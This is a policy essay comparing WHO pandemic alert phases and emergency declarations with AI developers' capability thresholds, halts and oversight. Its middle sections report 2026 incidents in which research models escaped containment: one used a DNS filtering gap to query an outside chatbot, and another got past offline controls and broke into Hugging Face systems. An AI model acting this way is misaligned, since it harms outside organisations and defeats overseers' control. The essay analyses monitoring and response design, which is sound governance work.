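The virus's mildness probably contributed to the delay. A cluster of H5N1 cases would have stood out because so many patients would have died, whereas doctors could mistake H1N1 for seasonal influenza. Containment was most feasible for viruses that doctors would notice quickly, but the Phase 4 condition did not distinguish these from viruses that were harder to notice.

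Several governments tried to keep the virus out even after the WHO had given up on containment. Mexico faced cancelled flights and cancelled pig exports. If a country's measures go beyond the WHO's advice and significantly disrupt travel or trade, the treaty requires the country to report them and explain the public health reasons. The Review Committee found no country that had done so on its own initiative.

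On 2 May the WHO decided to send its stockpiled antiviral drugs to Mexico and 71 lower-income countries. Roche had donated the drugs for a containment operation in one place, so it first had to agree to new terms. The first shipments arrived on 7 May, and 80 percent of the drugs had arrived by 15 May. The operation it had rehearsed was no longer possible, but the WHO could adapt quickly because it had already worked out how to store and ship the drugs.

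### Sleeping contracts

Some governments had gone further and committed money in advance through sleeping contracts, which were orders for pandemic vaccine that took effect only if the WHO declared a pandemic. Flynn reported that several European countries had such contracts. The contracts made sense because factories could make only a limited amount of vaccine, and a government that waited for a pandemic before ordering risked being at the back of the queue.

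Britain had advance contracts with GlaxoSmithKline and Baxter, and in 2009 it ordered 132 million doses, enough to vaccinate everyone twice. When demand was far lower than expected, Britain could leave the Baxter contract through a break clause. The GlaxoSmithKline contract had no such clause, so the government had to negotiate, and in April 2010 it settled for about 35 million doses. The independent review put the total cost of preparing for and responding to the pandemic, including vaccine, at about £1.2 billion.

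France ordered 94 million doses in 2009, assuming two doses each for 47 million people. One dose then proved sufficient for most adults, so the order could have covered more than the whole French population of about 64 million. France cancelled 50 million of the doses in January 2010, and fewer than six million people there had the vaccine. Poland bought no pandemic vaccine.

The declaration therefore determined when some contracts took effect, but not how much vaccine each country bought. Ministers chose the quantities using forecasts that proved too high. But Phase 6 was a poor trigger for a purchase because it measured only how far the virus had spread. The right size of order depended on how ill people became, how many doses each person needed and how many people would accept the vaccine. Critics who accused vaccine makers of influencing the WHO could also point to the contracts as a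 financial motive.

The British case suggests that a contract's exit terms can matter more than the trigger for signing it. A government could reserve factory capacity at an early alert and decide later how much vaccine to buy. Manufacturers would charge for that flexibility, since they would carry more of the risk of unsold vaccine.

### The 2013 guidance

In June 2013, the WHO replaced the six phases with four. The interpandemic phase is the time between pandemics. The alert phase begins when a new influenza subtype has infected people, the pandemic phase covers global spread, and the transition phase covers the return to normal as the global risk falls. These phases describe the global situation. Each country is supposed to choose its measures based on its own risk assessment, so it can act before the global phase changes or do less than its neighbours when it has few cases.

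This separated description from action, two of the uses that the Review Committee had wanted to keep apart. It also gave more work to national governments, about half of which had no triggers of their own in the earlier review. A health ministry that could not assess its own risk may have found the old phases more helpful, since a change of phase at least showed that other countries were acting.

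New guidance also did not stop governments from reacting to the word "pandemic". On 30 January 2020, the WHO declared COVID-19 a PHEIC, which had legal effect under the IHR. But many governments took strong measures only around 11 March, when the WHO's Director-General first called the outbreak a pandemic, a term with no legal effect under the IHR.

### What AI thresholds require

AI developers also use one threshold to describe a model, plan safeguards and trigger action. They have an advantage over the WHO because the organisation that declares that a threshold has been met also controls the model. The table compares the main requirements in Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

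| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Controls adopted in May 2025 to stop most thieves, but not sophisticated insiders | A set standard of security at High, and a stricter one at Critical | A recommended security level for each threshold, highest for automated AI research |
| Limits on deployment | Filters that block help with weapons, and vetting for users who want fewer restrictions | No release at High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | No general release until a company body approves the safety argument |
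| Notification | Public risk reports | Test results published with major releases | An aim to inform governments if a model poses a serious risk that safeguards do not address |
| Halting development | A promise to delay only past the AI research threshold, under conditions that depend on competitors | Safeguards needed during development at Critical, and a halt until the company has defined them | No automatic halt |

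The High and Critical levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* differ most in when safeguards apply. The framework requires safeguards before release at the High level. At the Critical level it also requires them during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. This matters for cyber capabilities because a model can attack other systems from inside the company training it, and restricting release alone would not address that danger.

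### Levels without a ready response

OpenAI's April 2025 framework did not specify what safeguards would be good enough at its Critical level. It required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified them.

The gap became important on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. OpenAI explained that a model at this level can, among other things, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. The company promised to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

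This activation was precautionary, and OpenAI had to write much of the response after it had begun. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published eleven days later, describes security requirements that the company had defined over the preceding weeks. Some of Astra's training and testing already met them and continued. A significant number of other jobs remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI also began monitoring all use of Astra that involved tools, such as programs that run code.

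OpenAI could argue that it followed its framework by stopping whatever fell short of the new standard, but a stricter reader could argue that the framework called for a complete halt until the standard was finished. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by defining the safeguards for the Critical level in the sixteen months between publishing the framework and reaching that level.

Other developers have similar gaps. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework included a level at which a model could reason about undermining human control without monitors being able to follow its reasoning. For that level, Google DeepMind said only that further safeguards might be needed and that researchers were still working on them. Anthropic defined the response for its old higher levels, but a single company probably could not have carried it out.

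A missing response is less dangerous if the developer stops when a model reaches the level. OpenAI's rule, as written, had this advantage. If the developer may continue, the level only records that the model has become more dangerous.

### What the law attaches

California's SB 53 does not prescribe what a developer must do when a model crosses a threshold. It does require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a response becomes a legal duty once the developer has written it down. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. Developers therefore have a reason to write weak responses, which leave them less to comply with.

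The law sets its own reporting deadlines after an incident, whether or not the developer has declared a threshold met. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The EU's Code of Practice goes further, requiring a developer that signs it to decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, the developer must take measures such as restricting the model, withholding it or withdrawing it from the market. The developer must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before release and notify it of serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to request measures from the developer, up to withdrawing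 a model from the EU market.

These laws have led to a second set of documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. According to this document, OpenAI's older framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the computing thresholds in the law. A model can therefore fall under the law because of the computing power used to train it, even if it triggers no special requirements under OpenAI's own thresholds.

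### OpenAI's halt in September 2026

OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 in response to an incident, rather than a test result showing that a model had crossed a capability threshold.

During a training task that involved searching for information, an internal OpenAI research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

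The monitoring worked in September, but the response was much slower than OpenAI's own rule required. In August the company had said that staff should pause a run if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was a false positive.

The halt also covered tool use by OpenAI's most capable models. The company decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run with better alignment training. It used the halt to find the cause and add blocks at two independent layers of its network.

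OpenAI had a more serious incident earlier, in July. During a cybersecurity test, a research model got past the controls meant to keep it offline and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused many research jobs that could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It later paused some training for two weeks and put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Anthropic also paused some training after its own models hacked outside organisations (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

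The main model involved in the July incident was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Astra, the model that might have reached the Critical level, was not involved. Levels based only on capability would have led the company to focus on Astra while the research model was escaping. Developers therefore need triggers based on a model's actions as well as its capabilities.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's safeguards more fully. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because the company cannot yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. In the later stages it relies more on the model's alignment and on filters, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表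 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These safeguards apply at each stage even if nobody has declared that the model has met a capability threshold.

The company also built a central system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If the system itself fails, output also stops, so a fault doesn't leave the models running, as it could with an ordinary emergency switch.

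The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem. If the September alert had arrived at the same speed and someone had ordered a halt as soon as they acknowledged it, the model would have stopped in under 19 minutes instead of more than two and a half hours. Detection would have taken up almost all of that time.

During the halt, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should in future have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in other dangerous industries. A safety case requirement would stop work unless someone can show that the risk is acceptable, whereas a capability threshold lets work continue until someone shows that the model has become dangerous. OpenAI described full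 safety cases as an aspiration, so outsiders can't yet hold the company to this requirement.

### Preparing the response before the trigger

Capability-based planning, which Mengesha and colleagues apply to AI crises, starts from what responders must be able to do. "Capability" here means the responders' abilities, not the model's. Planners might ask, for example, who could withdraw a model from thousands of customers in an hour, or restore a hospital's computers after an attack, and what staff, equipment and legal authority they would need. Those abilities would be useful in many emergencies, including ones nobody had written a threshold for. Similarly, the WHO's ability to ship antiviral drugs was useful after containment had failed. However, the approach doesn't specify when to act, so it can complement a trigger but not replace one.

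Governments could also link AI thresholds to an emergency system that officials already know. China's emergency response law has four warning levels, coloured blue, yellow, orange and red. A 2025 framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, uses similar colours for models. A yellow line gives early warning of a dangerous capability, and a red line marks a level of risk that developers should not exceed. If officials linked the two systems, a developer's finding could reach authorities that already have staff, legal powers and practice in emergencies.

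A model's yellow line and a yellow public warning mean different things, so the colours would not match automatically. Like the WHO's system, China's also has, to some extent, more levels than distinct responses. The law attaches one list of measures to blue and yellow warnings and adds a second list for orange and red, so the four levels have two main sets of responses. The system is also meant for events such as floods and epidemics, which happen in a particular place. A dangerous model may be in a single data centre or on thousands of computers abroad, so officials would first have to decide which authority should respond.

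### Design question: should every level have its own tested action?

Each level should require a specific action because a level without one is likely to cause argument at the worst time. Health ministries had to work out what Phase 6 added to Phase 5 while the virus was spreading, and OpenAI had to define safeguards for Astra while the model was already in development. A developer that must name and rehearse an action for each level will probably write fewer levels, which also makes the framework easier for outsiders to follow. Rehearsal can also expose faults that people miss in a written plan. An exercise covering the whole sequence from alert to shutdown might have revealed the fault in OpenAI's automatic shutdown before September.

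The argument against requiring every level to set off specific actions is that some levels are useful as warnings. The WHO's lower phases encouraged governments to prepare without telling them exactly what to do. An AI developer may also foresee a danger before anyone knows how to guard against it. If it could publish only levels with finished safeguards, it would have to leave out the most serious ones, and readers might conclude that those dangers didn't exist.

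A developer can meet both concerns by labelling some levels as warnings and stopping by default at every other level until adequate safeguards exist. Stopping needs no new science, and the developer can practise it, but it is expensive, and a company in a close race may not do it. The default is credible only if the developer has shown that it can stop its models and has said in advance which work would stop.

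**Contracts and laws tied to a declaration.** A developer usually knows about a dangerous capability before anyone else, so a law or contract that takes effect when the developer declares the capability can work quickly, without governments having to run their own tests first. Insurers, customers and security agencies could agree in advance on what they would do, as sleeping contracts let governments reserve vaccine before a pandemic.

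But each added consequence gives the developer another reason not to make the declaration, and shifts the argument from whether a model is dangerous to whether someone should pay. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, a major investor, once allowed OpenAI's board to end some of Microsoft's rights by declaring that it had achieved artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could outperform people at most economically valuable work. In October 2025 the companies changed the agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration.

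Lawmakers can instead attach consequences to events that outsiders can observe. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would allow federal authorities to halt AI models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a covered incident, without waiting for the developer to declare that a threshold had been met. But the shutdown would come after something had already gone wrong, which capability thresholds exist to prevent. A developer's declaration could therefore trigger early measures that are easy to reverse, such as notifying the government and tightening security, while larger purchases or a compulsory shutdown would need confirmation from outside the company.

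## Who decides, and with how much discretion

Who makes a declaration matters a great deal when it can trigger vaccine contracts, safeguards or a halt. The WHO's Director-General raised the influenza phase and declared international emergencies (PHEICs), but had less discretion over the phases. The upper phases had conditions about where a virus was spreading, which anyone with good laboratory data could in principle check. A PHEIC depends on the Director-General's judgement of how serious an event is and where it may lead.

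### A checklist and a judgement

The treaty's definition of a PHEIC contains no numbers, so the Director-General has to judge whether an event is "extraordinary". Under Article 12, the Director-General must consider factors including information from the affected country, the four notification questions, the Emergency Committee's advice, the scientific evidence and the likely effect on international traffic. The article does not rank them.

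Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) explains the procedure. A Director-General who thinks an event is a PHEIC must first consult the affected country's government. If the two agree, the Director-General asks the committee for its views on temporary recommendations, which do not bind governments. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, a separate procedure applies. In both cases, the committee's role is only advisory.

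In 2009 the committee could not choose when to advise, because only the Director-General could call a meeting and, as its chair, John Mackenzie, told the Review Committee, it "did not exist outside meetings". WHO staff sent members the questions on which Chan wanted advice, and officials from the affected countries briefed them. The chair then called on members in alphabetical order until they reached a consensus.

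Broad criteria also leave room for honest disagreement. In a survey described in the Review Committee's report to the WHO, researchers gave officials from 142 countries ten invented events and asked which ones a government should report under the treaty's four questions. A median of 82 percent of the officials agreed with a panel of seven experts on events the panel would have reported, compared with 51 percent on events it would not have reported. The officials often differed from the panel over whether there was a significant risk of international spread, which is also part of the PHEIC definition. Reporting too much does little harm when the reports go privately to the WHO, but a public alarm is harder to take back.

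Perhaps for that reason, the WHO used its freedom sparingly. By 2011 it had declared one PHEIC, although the Review Committee thought that several other events could have qualified, including the 2010 cholera outbreak in Haiti. The committee suspected that the WHO had set a high bar because the first declaration had taken so much staff time and money, and worried that governments would come to see the PHEIC as a tool only for events as rare as an influenza pandemic.

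### How discretion entered the phases

The phases were supposed to reduce discretion, but Chan decided to move to Phase 5 in a call with the Emergency Committee's chair, vice-chair and rapporteur that replaced a scheduled meeting of the full committee. The other members heard about the change before the public did, but nobody asked for their advice.

The Review Committee listed this among the WHO's shortcomings. A full meeting would have had something to decide, because the guidance worded the condition for the announcement in two ways and someone had to choose between them. The officers also considered the announcement's likely effect, since they wanted countries without cases to put their pandemic plans into action.

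Declaring Phase 6 was a harder decision for the WHO. At the World Health Assembly in May, governments including Britain, China and Japan asked the WHO to consider severity before declaring a pandemic. Mackenzie recalled that several countries made "quite an impassioned plea" for it to wait for good evidence of sustained transmission elsewhere. He said that Phase 6 had "a number of ramifications" and that the committee wanted to be "absolutely certain" first.

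The written condition did not mention severity or certainty. By 18 May, Japan had reported more than a hundred cases, many of them high-school students around Kobe and Osaka who had not travelled abroad. A strict reader could have called this a community outbreak in a second region, while a more cautious one could have seen school outbreaks that closures might still stop. The word "sustained" in the condition allowed both readings, so the WHO could wait without openly departing from its rule.

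The Review Committee later asked the Emergency Committee's members for their views by email. Eight of the 15 replied, along with one adviser. Some thought the WHO had waited too long to declare Phase 6, and none thought it had moved too soon. So few replies are weak evidence about the whole committee, but they fit Mackenzie's account.

Some respondents objected that their scientific findings had political and financial consequences, and suggested separate groups of scientific and policy advisers. With separate groups, the scientists could have reported in May 2009 whether the virus was spreading in a second region, without considering the consequences. Chan might still have waited, but she would have had to defend the delay as a policy choice. Instead, the committee raised its standard of proof because of what the declaration would trigger, and outsiders could not easily distinguish the scientific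 judgment from the policy judgment.

### Four emergencies and their committees

The table shows how seven of the nine PHEIC declarations came about. It omits polio in 2014 and Zika in 2016.

| Emergency | Committee first met | PHEIC declared | Committee's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | The same day | In favour |
| Ebola, West Africa | 6 August 2014 | 8 August 2014 | In favour |
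| Ebola, eastern Congo | October 2018 | 17 July 2019 | Against at three meetings, then in favour |
| COVID-19 | 22 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 | Divided, then in favour |
| Mpox | 23 June 2022 | 23 July 2022 | Against, then six in favour and nine against |
| Mpox, new variant | 14 August 2024 | The same day | In favour |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 19 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | In favour, after the declaration |

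**Ebola in West Africa.** The WHO declared an emergency two days after the committee first met, but it had convened the committee very late. Guinea had reported the outbreak in March 2014. By August, when the committee met, the virus had been spreading for months in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and more than 900 people had died. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, reviewed the response in 2015 and found the delay unjustifiable. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people. Nobody can say how many of them an earlier declaration would have saved, but foreign help increased substantially only after August.

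In a 2018 review of early PHEIC declarations, Steven Hoffman and Sarah Silverberg suggested that the world reacted faster when Americans were infected and when an outbreak did not coincide with holidays. With so few declarations to compare, this is only a hypothesis, but it would be troubling if true because neither factor appears in the treaty.

**Ebola in eastern Congo.** Four years later, the WHO did convene a committee early, and the committee advised against a declaration three times. In April 2019 it explained that there was "no added benefit" to declaring a PHEIC at that stage, a test that does not appear in the treaty. By June the virus had killed about 1,400 people and crossed into Uganda, but the committee still advised against a declaration because it thought the risk of wider international spread was low and the risk of damaging Congo's economy was high. On 14 July, laboratories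 confirmed a case in Goma, a city with an international airport. Three days later, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, Chan's successor, declared the emergency.

The committee's concern about economic harm was reasonable, since governments often respond to a PHEIC with travel bans. But it had based its decision about whether the event was an emergency on whether announcing one would help, which is a separate question.

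The WHO's emergency committee on COVID-19 met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree on whether to recommend declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). Several members thought it was too early because the only options were to declare an emergency or not, and the committee asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. Director-General Tedros declared a PHEIC on 30 January, after the committee had met again. In the week before the declaration, confirmed cases rose from 581 to 7,818, though some of the increase came from faster testing. An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf later concluded that Tedros could have declared the emergency on 22 January.

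The week's delay probably mattered less than governments' slow response to the declaration. If it had come a week earlier, they might not have used the extra time.

**Mpox.** In July 2022 the mpox committee divided again, six members in favour of a PHEIC and nine against. Those against pointed out that few patients had died, that most patients were men who had sex with men, and that a declaration could add to the stigma they faced. Those in favour pointed to rapid spread in countries that had rarely or never seen the disease. There were 17,186 reported cases in 75 countries, and 77 people had died, all but five of them in Africa. Tedros declared a PHEIC two days after the meeting, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support.

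The treaty allowed this because the vote was only advisory. Members disagreed less about the facts than about how to weigh low severity against wide spread, and a majority of experts has no special authority on that question. A single decision-maker could settle it quickly and answer for the result.

### Declaring first and consulting afterwards

In May 2026 Tedros went further and declared a PHEIC before the committee had met. The emergency was an outbreak of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, caused by Bundibugyo virus, which had no approved vaccine or treatment. Tedros had consulted both countries' health ministers, as the treaty requires. He said at a briefing three days after the declaration that he had seen a need for urgent action (WHO (2026)). The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him.

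WHO's published decision, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), gives Tedros's reasons under each part of the PHEIC definition. Congo had only eight confirmed cases, but 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, so there were probably many more infected people who had not been tested. Two travellers from Congo, with no apparent link to each other, had also tested positive in Kampala within 24 hours. Tedros concluded that the outbreak was potentially much larger than the official count. He treated the uncertainty as a reason to act, whereas in April 2009 the WHO had waited for laboratory evidence before leaving Phase 3.

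Speed led to one mistake. The first version of the statement included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, but a further test on the patient came back negative. The WHO corrected the sentence and added a dated note giving the old and new wording. It had failed to add such a note when it edited its pandemic web page in 2009. The other evidence was still enough to support the decision.

Early action did not contain the epidemic. By 17 November, Congo had recorded 11,613 confirmed cases, including 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Fighting in the affected provinces was the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. Money was also short. Völkerrechtsblog reports that the United States had cancelled about 80 percent of its aid agency's global health awards, which had paid for thousands of community health workers who could have noticed the outbreak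 sooner.

Some governments also reacted as the 2019 committee had feared. Tedros could decide when to raise the alarm, but not how governments would respond. The WHO had asked countries not to restrict travel or trade, but within days the United States barred travellers from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan, and Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same three countries for 90 days.

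### An alert below the emergency, and one above it

The Stocking panel proposed an intermediate alert in 2015, and the COVID-19 committee asked for one in 2020. The argument is that if the only choice is between a global emergency and no emergency, a cautious committee will hold back until the evidence is strong. A lower level would let the WHO warn governments and release money while the facts were still unclear. With one, the WHO could have recognised a serious regional danger in eastern Congo in 2018 without calling it a global one.

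Opponents of an intermediate alert level can point to the influenza phases, which gave the WHO several intermediate steps but did not prevent arguments over the top one. Each new level needs its own condition and response, and a committee that wants to avoid a PHEIC could use the lower alert as a substitute. Governments might also impose travel bans at the lower level, which would harm the affected country without bringing the help that a full declaration can.

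A warning does not have to be a formal level. The WHO already publishes notices about outbreaks that are not PHEICs, and the committee that reviewed the treaty after COVID-19 proposed a more prominent version, the World Alert and Response Notice. A regional body can also act on its own. In May 2026 the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention was consulting its advisers on whether to declare a continental emergency over Ebola, according to IPPS's *Day Zero* (2026). According to the same statement, the PHEIC declaration started the clock for the 100 Days Mission, an international effort to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of an emergency being declared. A late declaration therefore starts the clock late, but funders could avoid this delay by starting the work at an earlier warning.

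When governments amended the IHR in 2024, they added a level above the PHEIC, called a pandemic emergency. This is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions. The disease has spread widely in several countries, is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, is causing substantial social or economic disruption, and requires rapid international action involving whole governments and societies. A high risk is enough to meet each of the first three, so the Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency before the damage has occurred, which the 2009 conditions for Phase 6 did not allow.

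The amendments took effect in September 2025, and the 2026 Ebola emergency was the first PHEIC declared under them. Tedros decided in May that it was not a pandemic emergency. He decided the same after the committee met again in August, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). In November he continued the PHEIC, still without declaring a pandemic emergency.

The new top level may make the PHEIC easier to declare. Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat* describes the PHEIC as the WHO's second-highest alert, and Tedros could declare one while telling the public that the global risk was low. A Director-General in Chan's position could now declare a PHEIC for a virus like H1N1 and explain why it was not yet a pandemic emergency. One epidemic is too little evidence to show whether governments will treat the two levels differently.

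Google DeepMind has a comparable early warning for AI. It sets alert thresholds below its capability thresholds so that it has time to prepare before a model becomes dangerous. In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The company concluded that the model had not reached the capability threshold but that a successor might do so within months, and it planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. Acting on this kind of alert is an easier decision than raising a public alarm, because the preparations take place inside the company.

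### Who decides inside an AI developer

Under Anthropic's policy as of May 2025, staff wrote a report on what a model could do and sent it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. These two made the final decision. If they decided to go ahead with a model, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the directors.

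Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results, decides whether a model has reached a threshold and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and the board can reverse the leadership's decision. Google DeepMind assigns decisions to internal governance bodies. Its February 2025 framework gave three company councils as examples, but an outsider could not tell from it which council would have the final word on a given model.

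Like the WHO's, these arrangements separate advice from decision, but most of the advisers are company employees, whereas the Emergency Committee's members come from outside the WHO. The people who make the final decision are usually also responsible for the company's revenue, a problem the next section examines.

Timing is another weakness. A company has to assess a model before releasing it, so a planned release sets a deadline for the assessment. A model that only staff use has no release date, so its assessment can be delayed unless the policy sets a date. A similar delay occurred in West Africa in 2014, when the committee decided quickly once it met, but nobody had been obliged to convene it sooner.

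### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic made the first well-known precautionary activation in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards of its third safety level. The company had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons. It said that models' knowledge and abilities in this area had kept improving, and that it could no longer clearly rule out the danger as it had for every earlier model. It did rule out the need for the next level's safeguards, and it released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day under the lower standard.

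The wording of Anthropic's policy made this decision easier because the company had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show otherwise. In 2009, by contrast, moving to Phase 4 required showing that the virus was dangerous enough.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. The company treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the matching safeguards. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to be cautious. In August it did the same for the reasoning model in GPT-5.

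These decisions show that developers will sometimes act on uncertain evidence. But both companies had prepared the safeguards in advance and could release their products as soon as they applied them. The safeguards cost them some money and annoyed some legitimate users whose questions the filters blocked. OpenAI's later decision to slow the development of Astra was a harder test.

A precautionary activation can also leave it unclear whether the model crossed the threshold. Once the safeguards are in place, a company has less reason to pay for a long study to find out. Skipping the study is sensible if the safeguards are sufficient, but the company then learns little about whether its test was too cautious or not cautious enough, and it will need to know that when it sets the next threshold.

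### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's declaration of 10 November 2026 involved a different kind of uncertainty because it relied on an expected doubling in the rate of AI progress rather than an observed one. The company's threshold for automated AI research covers both. Anthropic made the declaration in an amended S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public.

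Five days earlier, METR had published its own assessment, based partly on internal data that Anthropic had shared. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

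METR's estimate does not settle whether current models had met the threshold, although it looks very much like an observed doubling. It covers well-specified tasks, which are easier for AI than open-ended research, whereas the threshold concerns AI progress as a whole. The baselines also differ, because METR compared the current rate with that of 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic's threshold uses the average pace from 2018 to 2024. If progress in 2024 and 2025 was already faster than that average, twice the 2024 and 2025 pace would be more than the threshold requires, at least on the tasks METR measured.

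Anthropic therefore had some freedom to choose the grounds for its declaration. Relying on expectation was more cautious in one respect, because it let the company act without first resolving a difficult measurement. It also meant Anthropic did not have to say that its existing models had crossed the line, which would have raised questions about when they had done so and why the August report had not found this. Avoiding those questions need not have been the motive, since the short announcement fits both explanations. A fuller account of the evidence could have helped readers choose between them.

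Readers could not get that account from METR, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up their own research. That is a serious reason, since spreading the methods could worsen the danger that the threshold exists to catch. But the redactions leave outsiders without most of the evidence for the decision. Tedros could publish case counts and test results for Ebola because they did not help anyone spread the virus.

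### Design question: compel the response or compel a decision?

A rule can require the response as soon as a model crosses a threshold. It can instead require someone to decide by a fixed date whether to respond, and to publish the reasons.

A compulsory response would have prevented the worst delay in the table, the one in eastern Congo. If the treaty's criteria had triggered the response automatically, the committee could not have added a test of whether a declaration would be useful. A compulsory response also protects the decision-maker from pressure. Governments would have had less reason to plead with Chan in May 2009 if she had had no power to wait, and an AI company's staff could tell impatient investors that they had no choice under the policy.

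A compulsory response needs a condition that people can check. They can count the regions with outbreaks, but they have to judge whether an event is "extraordinary". People can still argue about a checkable condition. In 2009 they argued over what counted as a sustained outbreak, and with AI they could argue over the tests or the wording of the threshold, particularly when a result falls just short. A strict reading of the Phase 6 condition might also have forced the WHO to declare a pandemic in May over outbreaks in Japanese schools, and brought vaccine contracts into force when most patients had mild illness.

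Requiring a decision with published reasons suits cases where the facts are clear but their importance is not. It allowed Tedros to disagree with nine of his 15 advisers on mpox, and his 2026 statement on Ebola gave readers something specific to challenge. In May 2009 it would have required Chan to say whether she was waiting for more evidence of spread or because the virus was mild. Mildness might have been a good reason to wait, but the public could have judged that reason only if she had stated it.

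Publishing reasons is a weak safeguard on its own. The Ebola committee published its reasons in April 2019, and critics immediately noticed that the reasons were not in the treaty, yet the declaration did not come until July. A deadline would have helped with COVID-19, where the committee's disagreement caused a week's delay. In West Africa in 2014, the committee first met too late for a deadline running from that meeting to help. The deadline has to run from an event the decision-maker does not control, such as a country's first report or the date of a test result.

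Automatic triggers and discretion can work together. The response could begin automatically at the deadline unless the decision-maker publishes reasons for holding it back that address the written criteria. Under this rule, the committee's split over COVID-19 on 23 January 2020 would have led to an emergency declaration that day. In eastern Congo, "no added benefit" would not have been an acceptable reason for holding back a declaration. Anthropic's 2025 rule worked in much the same way, applying safeguards unless the company could show that a model did not need them.

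This default is easiest to defend for measures that a developer has already prepared and can undo, such as filters or tighter security. Automatically halting all development would be much more expensive if the test was wrong, and companies would have a strong reason to set the threshold too high. For a halt, it may be more realistic to require a decision within days or weeks of the test result. Some of the evidence will be too dangerous to publish, as Anthropic argued in November. An outside reviewer who has seen all of it could then state publicly whether it supports the company's reasons, including when the company decides to continue.

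## Conflicts of interest among those who advise and decide

People can trust outside advice more easily when they know whether the adviser stands to gain from it. In June 2010, two reports questioned the independence of the WHO's advisers. One was a joint investigation by the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom. The other was Paul Flynn's report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly.

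The two reports claimed that the WHO had not published its advisers' ties to drug companies, that those ties had shaped its long-term guidance, and that they had influenced its declaration of a pandemic. Newspapers treated these claims as one scandal, but the evidence is strong for the first, suggestive for the second, and very weak for the third.

### Ties the WHO did not publish

In *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”*, the journalists Cohen and Carter (2010) concentrated on 2004 guidance that told governments how to use vaccines and antiviral drugs in a pandemic. They traced it to an October 2002 meeting in Geneva. Representatives of Roche, the maker of oseltamivir, and of the vaccine maker Aventis Pasteur attended alongside the scientists.

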